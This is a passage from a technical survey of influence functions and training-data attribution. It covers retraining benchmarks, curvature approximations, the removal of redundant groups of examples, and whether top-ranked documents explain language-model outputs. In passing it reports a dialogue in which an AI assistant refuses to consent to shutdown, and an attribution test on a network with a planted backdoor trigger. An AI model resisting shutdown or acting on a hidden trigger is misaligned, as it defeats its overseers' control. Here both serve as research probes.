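To find out how much these approximations matter, researchers compare influence estimates with the results of retraining. Deleting one example usually has too small an effect to measure, so they retrain on random subsets, typically half of the data. For each subset $S_j$, they train several networks from different random seeds and average the output at a test point $x$. The predicted output is the sum of the estimated influences of the examples in the subset, with signs chosen so that a positive influence raises the output. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two lists:

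$$\mathrm{LDS}(x)=\rho\Big(\big\{\overline{f}(x;S_j)\big\}_j,\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,x)\big\}_j\Big),$$

where $\overline{f}$ is the average output and $\tau(z,x)$ the estimated influence of $z$. A score of 1 means that the estimates rank the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Researchers usually report the average over many test points.

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining, but not whether the training data cover a test point. Multiplying all the influences on one test point by a thousand leaves its LDS unchanged, so the score doesn't measure whether influences are comparable between test points. With exact curvature, the LDS also stays the same if a component along completely flat directions is added to the test gradient. A method could therefore have a perfect LDS and still not show that the training data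 don't determine a prediction.

### Gains from better curvature

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to measure how much each approximation worsened the influence estimates. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they retrained 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the data. They also measured the error of each approximate inverse Hessian by applying it to a training gradient, multiplying the result by the true Hessian, and comparing the product with the original gradient.

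The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix generally had the highest LDS, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For eight-layer networks, the table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total rise in error and fall in LDS.

| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
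|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. A negative share means that the LDS rose slightly.)

The approximation steps with the largest errors don't always harm predictions most. After 1,000 epochs, separating the layers accounted for 8% of the error but almost half of the drop in LDS. The differences between methods were smaller by then, so a better curvature approximation matters less in a network that has nearly converged.

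Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found larger gains when they replaced EK-FAC with ASTRA. They tested the two methods on fully connected networks, ResNet-9 (a convolutional network for photographs), and the language model GPT-2. The GPT-2 test required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA had an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its estimates over several trained networks often raised this to 0.6. On ResNet-9, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers.

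This is good evidence that some of the disappointing results for influence functions come from poor solutions to the equations. But a rank correlation of 0.6 leaves much of the variation between retrained models unexplained. Hong and colleagues also measured error only on training gradients, so their figures don't show how accurate the approximations are in directions that the training data don't constrain.

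### Negative results in language models

Li and colleagues tested influence functions on Llama 2 and Mistral, language models with about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. In one test, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. After the model gave a harmful reply, they checked whether the example ranked most influential was harmful. A randomly chosen example would be harmful 8% of the time.

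| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf, an approximation designed for LoRA | 7.3% | 10.0% |

Accuracy for Llama 2 was far below chance, which suggests that the ranking reflected something unrelated to the reply, such as the length of the training gradients. LiSSA usually gave nearly the same results as using no curvature. Heavy damping could explain this, and so could stopping the solver early, since LiSSA usually starts from the test gradient. Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC or ASTRA, so their results don't show that a more accurate approximation of curvature would also fail.

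They also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which needn't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it complied with changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula multiplies the parameter shift by the test gradient. Influence therefore also depends on the direction of the shift, and two shifts of equal length can have very different effects.

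Yu and colleagues found that the loss function can matter as much as the curvature. They taught made-up facts to the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 and found that repetition weakens attribution. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

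They then used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing facts to training documents. They removed the documents ranked most influential, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means the method found documents on which that accuracy depended. The usual training loss shrinks the gradients of words that the model predicts confidently, as in logistic regression. Yu and colleagues removed this effect by using the log-odds instead.

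| Method | Fall in accuracy, usual loss | Fall in accuracy, revised method |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

(Figures are for the largest number of documents removed. For EK-FAC and the method without curvature, the revision also kept only the ten highest-scoring words in each document.)

EK-FAC did much better than the method without curvature under both losses, which is direct evidence that curvature can help in a language model. But changing the loss raised TRAK's result fivefold. This supports ranking examples by residual-free influence, the remedy from the regression section.

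Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with EK-FAC in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used it to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. The models had one to seven billion parameters. They took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking and tried deleting them, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses. The training data stayed in the same order, so reshuffling couldn't cause differences between runs.

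Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the responses as refusals reliably made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those Luo and colleagues got by rewriting random examples. The ranking therefore found examples relevant to the behaviour, even though it didn't predict the effect of changing their weights.

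More accurate curvature does not always improve the ranking. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models from scratch with and without the data for particular facts or grammatical patterns, then checked whether influence could find those data. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues gave no clear improvement, although it mattered considerably in Hong and colleagues' digit networks. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients and scaled them to length 1, which may have hidden the benefit. They also measured retrieval rather than the LDS.

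The choice of attribution method can change which training examples appear important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples. Agreement between methods that used different kinds, such as gradients and word overlap, was low and varied by task. Given this disagreement, a user shouldn't treat one method's list as the definitive support for a prediction, though even methods that agree can both be wrong.

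### Sensitivity to damping and compression

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how damping and compression affect predictions of retraining, using networks trained on digits, photographs and text. They calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings also differed between datasets.

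The right amount of damping depends on how many numbers are kept per gradient. Earlier work on TRAK found that its LDS could fall when it kept more numbers. Wang, Deng and colleagues traced this drop to damping that was too light for the larger size. With suitable damping, keeping more numbers improved the LDS.

Damping that improves the LDS can still make a coverage score less informative. For example, the variance score of a completely flat direction is 101 times that of a direction with curvature 0.01 when $\lambda=0.0001$, but only twice as high when $\lambda=0.01$. Wang, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to choose the damping without retraining, but their analysis assumes that the test point comes from a distribution similar to that of the training data. That assumption fails for many of the inputs that a coverage score should detect.

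Wang, Nguyen and colleagues studied directions of low curvature more directly. They computed influence for networks trained on digits and clothing, using only directions with curvature above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the sharpest directions. It also kept rising as the solver ran for longer, even after the sharp directions had converged. Discarding directions of low curvature therefore worsens predictions of retraining as well as coverage scores. But only directions with some curvature can affect the LDS, so this experiment doesn't test the completely flat ones.

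Evidence on coverage itself is scarce. None of these studies tested how changing the damping, the compressed size or the curvature approximation affects how well a score separates covered test points from uncovered ones. Hong and colleagues ignored all directions with curvature below 0.0001 and didn't try other cutoffs. Yu and colleagues set EK-FAC's damping to $10^{-12}$. With that damping, a completely flat direction would get a variance score of a trillion if EK-FAC preserved its zero curvature, and could get almost any lower score if it did not.

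A small network would allow a direct test. One could remove a class from the training data, as Nodet and George did, and compute the variance score of the missing images with the exact Gauss–Newton matrix and with each approximation, at several levels of damping. If K-FAC ranked the missing images below ordinary ones while the exact matrix ranked them above, the approximation would be the cause. If both ranked them below, a more accurate curvature estimate wouldn't help.

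## Redundant examples and the removal of groups

Even with exact curvature, the influence of a single example can hide how well the training data cover a test point. If a hundred near-copies support a prediction, deleting one barely changes the prediction because ninety-nine remain, but deleting them all may leave it unsupported. An example with low influence might therefore be irrelevant to the prediction or have many substitutes.

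Real datasets contain a lot of this redundancy. *When unlearning is free* (2025) used influence to find training images in CIFAR-10 that had little effect on the model. In some cases, a model retrained without a set of these images still classified all of them correctly. On a dataset of food photographs, retrained models did better on the removed images when those images had closer neighbours in the training set.

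### Deleting a hundred copies

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples includes 100 copies of one example, which has a value of 1 for one feature, 0 for every other feature, and a label of 1. That feature is 0 in the other 9,900 examples, so only the copies determine its weight. If we fit the model by least squares with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the regression section, the prediction for a test input identical to the copies is $100/100.1$, or 0.999. Each copy has a residual of about 0.001.

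If we delete $k$ copies, the sum of their influences and the exact formula give

$$\text{predicted fall} = \frac{0.1\,k}{100.1^2}, \qquad \text{actual fall} = \frac{0.1\,k}{100.1\,(100.1-k)}.$$

| Copies deleted | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0.0009 | 0.0089 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 0.0010 | 0.090 | 91 |
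| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 1,001 |

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing any one copy almost exactly, but the sum of the estimates for all hundred copies is a thousand times smaller than the actual effect of removing them all. This is because the prediction barely changes until nearly all the copies are removed, and it is still 0.909 when only one remains.

Adding up residual-free influences has the opposite problem. The sum gives the fall from changing the copies' labels to zero while keeping them in the data. For fifty copies it is 0.50, five hundred times the actual fall from deleting them. The sum is correct when we delete all hundred, but to rely on it we would have to know beforehand that no other copies exist.

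### Lost curvature and interaction

The exact formula for deleting a group from a linear regression shows where the error comes from. Let $a_S(x)$ list the group's residual-free influences on the prediction at $x$, let $r_S$ list its residuals, and let $L_S$ be the part of the hat matrix that belongs to the group. The prediction changes by

$$-\,a_S(x)^\top (I - L_S)^{-1}\, r_S.$$

The sum of influences omits $L_S$. The diagonal of $L_S$ contains the leverage of each example. Deleting an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the resulting change is larger than the influence formula predicts. The off-diagonal entries describe how the examples interact. Deleting one copy of an example raises the leverage of the other copies, so the next deletion has a larger effect.

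In our example, each copy has a leverage of about 0.01, so correcting for the curvature lost by removing that copy raises the estimate by 1%. Interaction between copies accounts for almost all of the remaining error. Losses other than squared error add another source of error, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

We can't always predict how far the sum of the influences will fall below the actual effect of removing a group. Suppose two examples don't interact and have influences of $+1$ and $-1$ on a prediction, with leverages of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Their influences add up to zero, but deleting both changes the prediction by $1/0.1 - 1/0.9$, or about 8.9.

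### Why group estimates still rank well

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) raised the problem of clusters in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* and expected it to make influence estimates inaccurate. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and deleted about 1,700 groups from each, with group sizes from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they chose many groups whose members shared a feature value, had similar gradients, or all strongly influenced the same test point.

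The rank correlation between the summed influences and the actual effects of removing the groups was surprisingly high, between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums were usually too small, but they did not consistently understate the effect on test loss for groups whose removal lowered it.

To explain this, Koh and colleagues compared the sums with a single Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the group before estimating the change. The Newton step was close to the actual effect on most datasets, so most of the sums' error came from ignoring the lost curvature, including the interactions. They also proved that for a group of copies of one example, the Newton estimate lies between the sum of influences and $1 + \sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times that sum, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If no direction in our example has a curvature above 100, this upper limit is 1,001, the same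 as the factor in the last row of the table.

They could not explain why the summed influences ranked the groups so well, since their theory allows much worse rankings. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, suggest that most examples in these datasets need a similar correction. If every influence is too small by about the same factor, the sums are wrong but their order is right. Rubinstein and Hopkins also found an exception in a classifier of cats and dogs, where different ways of choosing groups led to different errors and the sums ranked the groups wrongly.

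This good ranking is only limited evidence that influence functions can measure coverage. The correction is largest when few remaining examples resemble the deleted ones, which is when a prediction loses its support, but most groups in a large dataset leave plenty of similar examples behind. Searching for the most damaging small group is a harder test, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) presents cases where approximations fail at this search on unaltered natural data.

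### Rescaling each example

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct each example's influence for the curvature lost when that example is removed. In logistic regression, this means dividing the influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of leverage that includes the model's uncertainty about the example. They then add up the corrected influences, and the whole calculation takes hardly any more computation than ordinary influence.

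In tests on classifiers of images, emails and sounds, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training data deleted, the rescaled method was much more accurate than the ordinary sum and usually close to the Newton step. The improvement was largest when there were few examples per feature. In another test, a mislabelled test image was added to the training data, and both methods were used to estimate how removing it would change the prediction for that image. Ordinary influence greatly understated the change, while the rescaled version came close.

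Rescaling therefore helps when a prediction depends on an isolated example, but it barely raises the estimate for deleting all hundred of our copies, from 0.00100 to 0.00101. The theorem behind the method assumes that different examples overlap little, and its guarantee covers deleting at most 49 of the copies.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, also from 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow. They consider logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features, where $d$ and the number $k$ of deleted examples are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For random groups, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average errors are

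$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{influence relative to the Newton step: } \frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

With 512 features and eight deleted examples, the second quantity is about eight times the first. For the worst possible group, the advantage disappears once $k$ exceeds $d$, because both errors then grow as $k^2/n^2$.

They also propose multiplying the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$ to allow for the smaller dataset. This factor brought the sum close to the Newton step when they deleted random examples from simulated data and from film reviews. Our copies make up 1% of the training set, so the factor is only 1.01 for them. Near-copies are very unlikely when features are normally distributed, so we can learn little about redundancy from the analysis.

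### Adding second-order terms

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, extend the estimate to include products between members of the group. In the regression formula, we can write the inverse as a series:

$$(I - L_S)^{-1} = I + L_S + L_S^2 + \dots$$

Ordinary influence keeps the first term. If the group is a small share of the training data, the second-order estimate roughly amounts to keeping the first two. That estimate works well when the group provides little of the support for a prediction, because the later terms are then tiny. For our copies, $L_S$ has an eigenvalue of 0.999, so the terms hardly shrink from one to the next. The second-order estimate for deleting all hundred copies is about 0.002, which is twice the first-order estimate but still five hundred times too small.

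Basu and colleagues tested the second-order term using logistic regression on handwritten digits. When they deleted half of the training data, the term raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects by more than 55%. It also helped with smaller groups if all their members came from the same class. For a network with two hidden layers, the estimates with and without the term were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects.

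Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order estimate of how the parameters move and improve the estimate of how the output responds. If $u_S$ is the sum of the group's inverse-Hessian-weighted gradients, $N$ the number of training examples, and $H_f$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output $f$, their estimate of the effect of deletion is

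$$\frac1N \nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S.$$

The second term is a sum over pairs of examples. Heo and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but complementary if their labels differ, because together they then help locate the boundary between the classes.

The tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, and used groups of similar examples. The estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in every case, up to 0.67 higher than ordinary influence. Adding the second-order term from Basu and colleagues either made little difference or made the estimate substantially worse. The output in these tests was the average loss on held-out data, so they don't show how well the method works for a single test point.

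The extra term can't correct a badly wrong estimate of the parameter shift. If $f$ is the prediction of a linear model, $H_f$ is zero, so the term vanishes. If $f$ is instead half the squared error on a test example with a label of 1, the method predicts that deleting all hundred of our copies raises $f$ by 0.0000015, but it actually rises by 0.5.

### Splitting a group into clusters

A sum can also hide disagreement within a group, since it may be close to zero when half the members raise a prediction and half lower it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ordinary group estimate is the centre of a set of points, one for each member, and uses the spread of those points to measure what the estimate leaves out. For a particular output, this measure is half the variance of the members' influences. It increased with the error of the group estimate in a logistic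 regression, a digit network and ResNet-9.

However, a small spread does not guarantee that the sum is accurate. Our hundred copies all have the same influence, so their spread is zero, yet the error in the sum is very large.

Choi and colleagues also split each group into two clusters and adjust each cluster's contribution, using a calculation that includes the curvature of the deleted examples. For the copies, this adjustment multiplies the sum by 1,001 and recovers the correct answer, even without splitting them.

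In their tests, splitting the groups instead of adjusting each one as a whole raised $R^2$, the share of variation that the estimates explain, from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9. But they deleted random groups, which seldom include all the examples that support a prediction. They also compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response rather than with the results of retraining, so the high scores don't mean that the method predicts those results equally well.

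### Measuring lost information

All of these methods estimate how far a prediction moves. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask instead how much more uncertain it becomes. They treat the network as a linear model whose features are its gradients, and score a group by the rise in the entropy of the prediction when the group is missing. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a normal distribution, the rise depends only on the variances:

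$$\text{information loss}(S;x) = \tfrac12\log\frac{v_{-S}(x)}{v(x)},$$

where $v$ is the variance score from the full training data and $v_{-S}$ the score without the group. The assumed noise variance acts as the damping, and the units are *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

For our test input, deleting one copy loses 0.005 nats, deleting fifty loses 0.35, and deleting all hundred loses 3.5. The losses from deleting each copy alone add up to only 0.5, so scoring the whole group accounts for redundancy that the sum misses. The ratio of variances inside the logarithm also equals the factor by which the sum of influences in the table was too small.

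This score is closer to a measure of coverage than a sum of influences is, for two reasons. It doesn't depend on the labels, so a group that the model fits perfectly still counts as support. It also measures how undetermined the prediction becomes when the group is removed, whereas influences can cancel or vanish even when the removal leaves the prediction with no support.

A score of zero is still ambiguous if we test only some groups. In the three-axis example from the regression section, no training example lies along the third axis, so deleting any group loses no information there. Deleting the entire training set resolves the ambiguity. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the information loss is 3.5 nats on the first axis, which has 100 examples, 1.2 on the second, which has one, and 0 on the third. Unlike the sum of squared influences, this loss falls steadily as coverage gets worse. But it measures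 the share of the original uncertainty that the data removed, so a test input ten times as far out along the same axis gets the same score, even though its prediction is less certain.

Finding the most informative group is difficult because each member may look unimportant while the others are present. Tailor and colleagues pick examples one at a time, which is not guaranteed to find the best group. They also offer a score that takes less compute to calculate, *information gain*, which measures how much uncertainty a group would remove if it were the only training data. The two scores agree when the assumed noise is very high, but both then become sums of squared similarities, so a hundred copies of an example count a hundred times as much as one, and neither score accounts for redundancy.

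In one test, a hidden behaviour was planted in a CIFAR-10 network using fifty altered training images per class. The task was to recover those images from a test image that triggered the behaviour. The top fifty results by information loss contained all of them on average. The recovery rate was 6% with EK-FAC influence and 1% with TRAK, but 98.5% with plain similarity between the network's internal representations. Most of information loss's advantage over influence therefore probably comes from ignoring the residuals.

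Tailor and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked examples from the same class as a test image, retrained the network, and counted how often its answer changed from correct to wrong. Their scores did best on clothing images, while TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. These experiments show that the method finds examples that predictions depend on, but they don't test whether the total information loss separates covered test points from uncovered ones.

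### Tests on language models

The interaction-aware version is the only corrected group estimate that has been tested on a large language model, and the test was of choosing training data. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 fine-tuning examples from about 270,000 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with their method, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 19.4 with the examples chosen by ordinary influence and 46.8 with random examples.

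The likely reason is redundancy. In smaller tests on images of digits, selecting by ordinary influence gave images from only a few classes, while the interaction-aware version gave a set about as varied as random selection. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that the most influential examples often form clusters, but that rewarding diversity can favour outliers. Better selection doesn't show that the estimates predict the effect of deleting a group from a language model's training data.

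Tailor and colleagues tested the information-loss score on BERT, a much smaller language model that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they deleted few examples, EK-FAC influence tended to find groups whose removal did more damage, but information loss caught up as the groups grew. Rubinstein and Hopkins used BERT only to turn film reviews into features for a logistic regression, and the tests of the second-order and clustering methods used no language models.

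Ordinary influence can still find groups that matter in language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used it to select sentences that might help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing direct examples of it. In all 75 comparisons, retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group. These deletions had much more consistent effects than those by Luo and colleagues in the previous section. The comparisons with random groups support using influence to choose which sentences to remove, but they don't test whether the sum of influences correctly predicts the size of the effect.

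## Whether the top-ranked training examples show coverage in language models

Influence functions produce a ranked list of training documents for a language model's answer, and the user must decide whether those documents support the answer. A listed document can be *relevant*, meaning that training on it made the answer more likely. It can *contain the answer*. It can also be *needed*, meaning that a model trained without it would answer differently. Suppose a model correctly names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. An article about how countries choose their capitals might be relevant without mentioning Warsaw. A travel guide might state the fact but not be needed, because many other pages state it too.

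Whether a document contains the answer is the easiest of these to establish, because the reader can check by reading it. If the document states the answer, then the training data contain it, even if the influence estimate was wrong. Establishing relevance requires the reader to trust the estimate or test it, and establishing need requires someone to retrain the model.

### What the lists contained in large models

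Grosse and colleagues compared the top-ranked training sequences for models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One comparison used a dialogue in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smaller model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the larger model, the top sequence came from a story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These two shared few words with the dialogue, but they were also about wanting to go on living.

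The lists were easier to interpret for simple factual questions, such as which index economists use to measure inflation. The top 100 sequences often contained the information needed to answer them, whatever the size of the model. But a document that states the fact in the opposite order to the question could be missing from the list.

A short list of top-ranked sequences also leaves out most of the positive influence. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect these figures understate the concentration, because random noise adds many small positive values to the total. But even the top sequences had modest effects. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In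 the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted, and values above 0.1 were rare.

An influence of 0.1 is small. Suppose training raised the probability of a completion from one in a million to one in two, an increase of 13.1 in log-probability. If influences added up, it would take 131 sequences with an influence of 0.1 each to produce that increase, and a person who read the top ten would have seen less than a tenth of the total influence.

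Grosse and colleagues also left out of their displayed lists the sequences in which nearly all the influence came from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They couldn't tell whether such sequences were errors or real influences that a reader would not recognise.

### Why the same examples top many lists

An example's influence depends partly on how far it moves the parameters. An example that moves them far enough can outrank better matches for many different test points. Badly fitted examples often do this because they have large loss gradients. Dawid and colleagues add that unusual examples often do it too, when their gradients point in directions where the loss is flatter.

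*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often this happens. It identified the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, using both ordinary influence and a corrected version called *relative influence*. The table shows how many different training images ranked first for at least one test image, and the average probability the model gave to their labels.

| Model and data | Different images, ordinary | Probability, ordinary | Different images, relative | Probability, relative |
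|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2,704 | 0.17 | 8,582 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 2,279 | 0.43 | 8,264 | 0.92 |

With ordinary influence, the same poorly fitted images repeatedly ranked first. Such a list is useful for finding mislabelled data but does little to explain a particular prediction.

Relative influence limits how far an example may move the parameters. Giving example $z_i$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves them a distance of $|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)\rVert$. If this distance can't exceed $\delta$, the example can change the test loss by at most

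$$\delta\,\frac{|\mathcal{I}(z_i)|}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)\rVert}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, the fraction alone determines their ranking. Its numerator and denominator both scale with the length of the example's parameter shift, so only the shift's direction affects the ranking. Another version limits the change in the model's losses instead and divides the influence by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

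Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to guess the language of surnames. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The training examples ranked highest by ordinary influence were Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai". Those ranked highest by relative influence were Russian names with the same ending as "Vasyukov", such as "Haryukov".

They then tested the digit model by removing the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images and retraining. The loss on the test image rose by an average of 0.0106 for ordinary influence, 0.0084 for relative influence, and 0.0048 for the nearest image in pixel distance. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but removing the image chosen by ordinary influence changed the losses on the training set eleven times as much as removing the one chosen by relative influence.

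In linear regression, the version that divides by self-influence equals $a_i(x)/\sqrt{\ell_i}$, apart from its sign. The residual cancels, so a well-fitted example can rank as high as a badly fitted one, as long as its residual isn't zero. Language model studies often scale the test gradient to length 1 as well, which turns the score into a cosine between the two gradients after adjusting for curvature. This doesn't change the ranking for a given test point, but it changes what we can learn from the highest score. The table shows this for the three-axis example from the regression section, with a damping of 0.1.

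| Test input | Variance score | Highest relative influence | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis (100 training examples) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Second axis (one example) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| One unit along both the second and third axes | 10.9 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Third axis (no examples) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The highest cosine is 1 whether one training example supports the prediction or a hundred do. But it falls to 0.29 when part of the test gradient lies along an axis with no training examples, while the highest relative influence stays at 0.95. A user who wants the scores to reflect coverage as well as similarity should therefore normalize both gradients. The language model studies below evaluate rankings rather than the size of the top score, so they don't show how well normalizing both gradients would work in practice.

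### Removing a property and searching for it

To test whether a list contains the right documents, we need to know which documents the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by controlling the training data. Their test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and split the training data into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
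2. Train one model on all the data and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those questions, and measure what share of the top ten have the property.

They tested four grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the pattern. For example, one pair contrasts the correct "The boy hurt himself" with the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text.

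| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Share of top ten, K-FAC | Share of top ten, TrackStar | Share of top ten, no curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |
| Words that need a negation or similar context ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
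| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |

K-FAC found the most sentences with the pattern in every row, but for reflexives, about seven of its top ten sentences contained no reflexive. Many of these were still related to the pattern. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with the subject.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared these methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse than the best method on the other two patterns. Its perfect score is partly a result of the design, because the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive and the researchers used a word list to decide which training sentences counted as having one.

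Influence also depended heavily on exact words. Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten that had the right pattern, 79% to 99% used the same key word as the test sentence, depending on the pattern. These lists are therefore better evidence that the model learned how to use "himself" than that it learned a general rule about reflexives.

For reflexives, models trained on less data had a higher share of correct sentences in the top ten, but for the other patterns the share changed little with scale. All of these models are small, with at most 356 million parameters, so the shares may differ in a model of the size that Grosse and colleagues studied.

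Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training examples by the difference in influence, which requires a correct answer and a wrong one to compare it with. A user would usually have less information. When they used only the correct sentence, the results were similar for quantifiers and questions but much worse for reflexives and for words like "anymore". They also measured the share of matching sentences in the top ten for test questions that the model had not learned. It was usually lower than for learned questions, as expected if the list reflects what the model learned, but the gap was small for reflexives and questions, so someone who counted matching sentences would have trouble telling a learned answer from an unlearned one.

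### Finding the documents that state a fact

Facts were harder to trace than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, each linking two names, such as a city and its country. Since the first corpus contained few of these facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The model had to rank the right answer above all the alternatives in three phrasings.

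At most 35% of the top ten sentences from any influence method were correct for the first corpus, and at most 26% for Wikipedia. A sentence counted as correct if it mentioned both names, even if it didn't state how they were related, so the share that contained the answer was probably lower. TrackStar did best, closely followed by K-FAC. Both beat keyword search when the ranking used the difference between the correct and incorrect answers. Keyword search did much better when it used only the correct answer, because taking the difference removes almost everything except the name that changes.

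Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two names. Scaling gradients to length 1 caused another problem, because it gives a fragment the same weight as a paragraph that explains the fact. About 22% of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which a single name makes up most of the text.

The retraining results also show that a model may not need the sentences that contain an answer. The Wikipedia model learned 659 of the facts the corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence in which they found both names in a fact, and for the less common names, every sentence that mentioned either one. The retrained model still got 398 of the 659 facts right, or 60%. It may have learned them from wording the filter missed, guessed a common answer, or inferred them from related facts.

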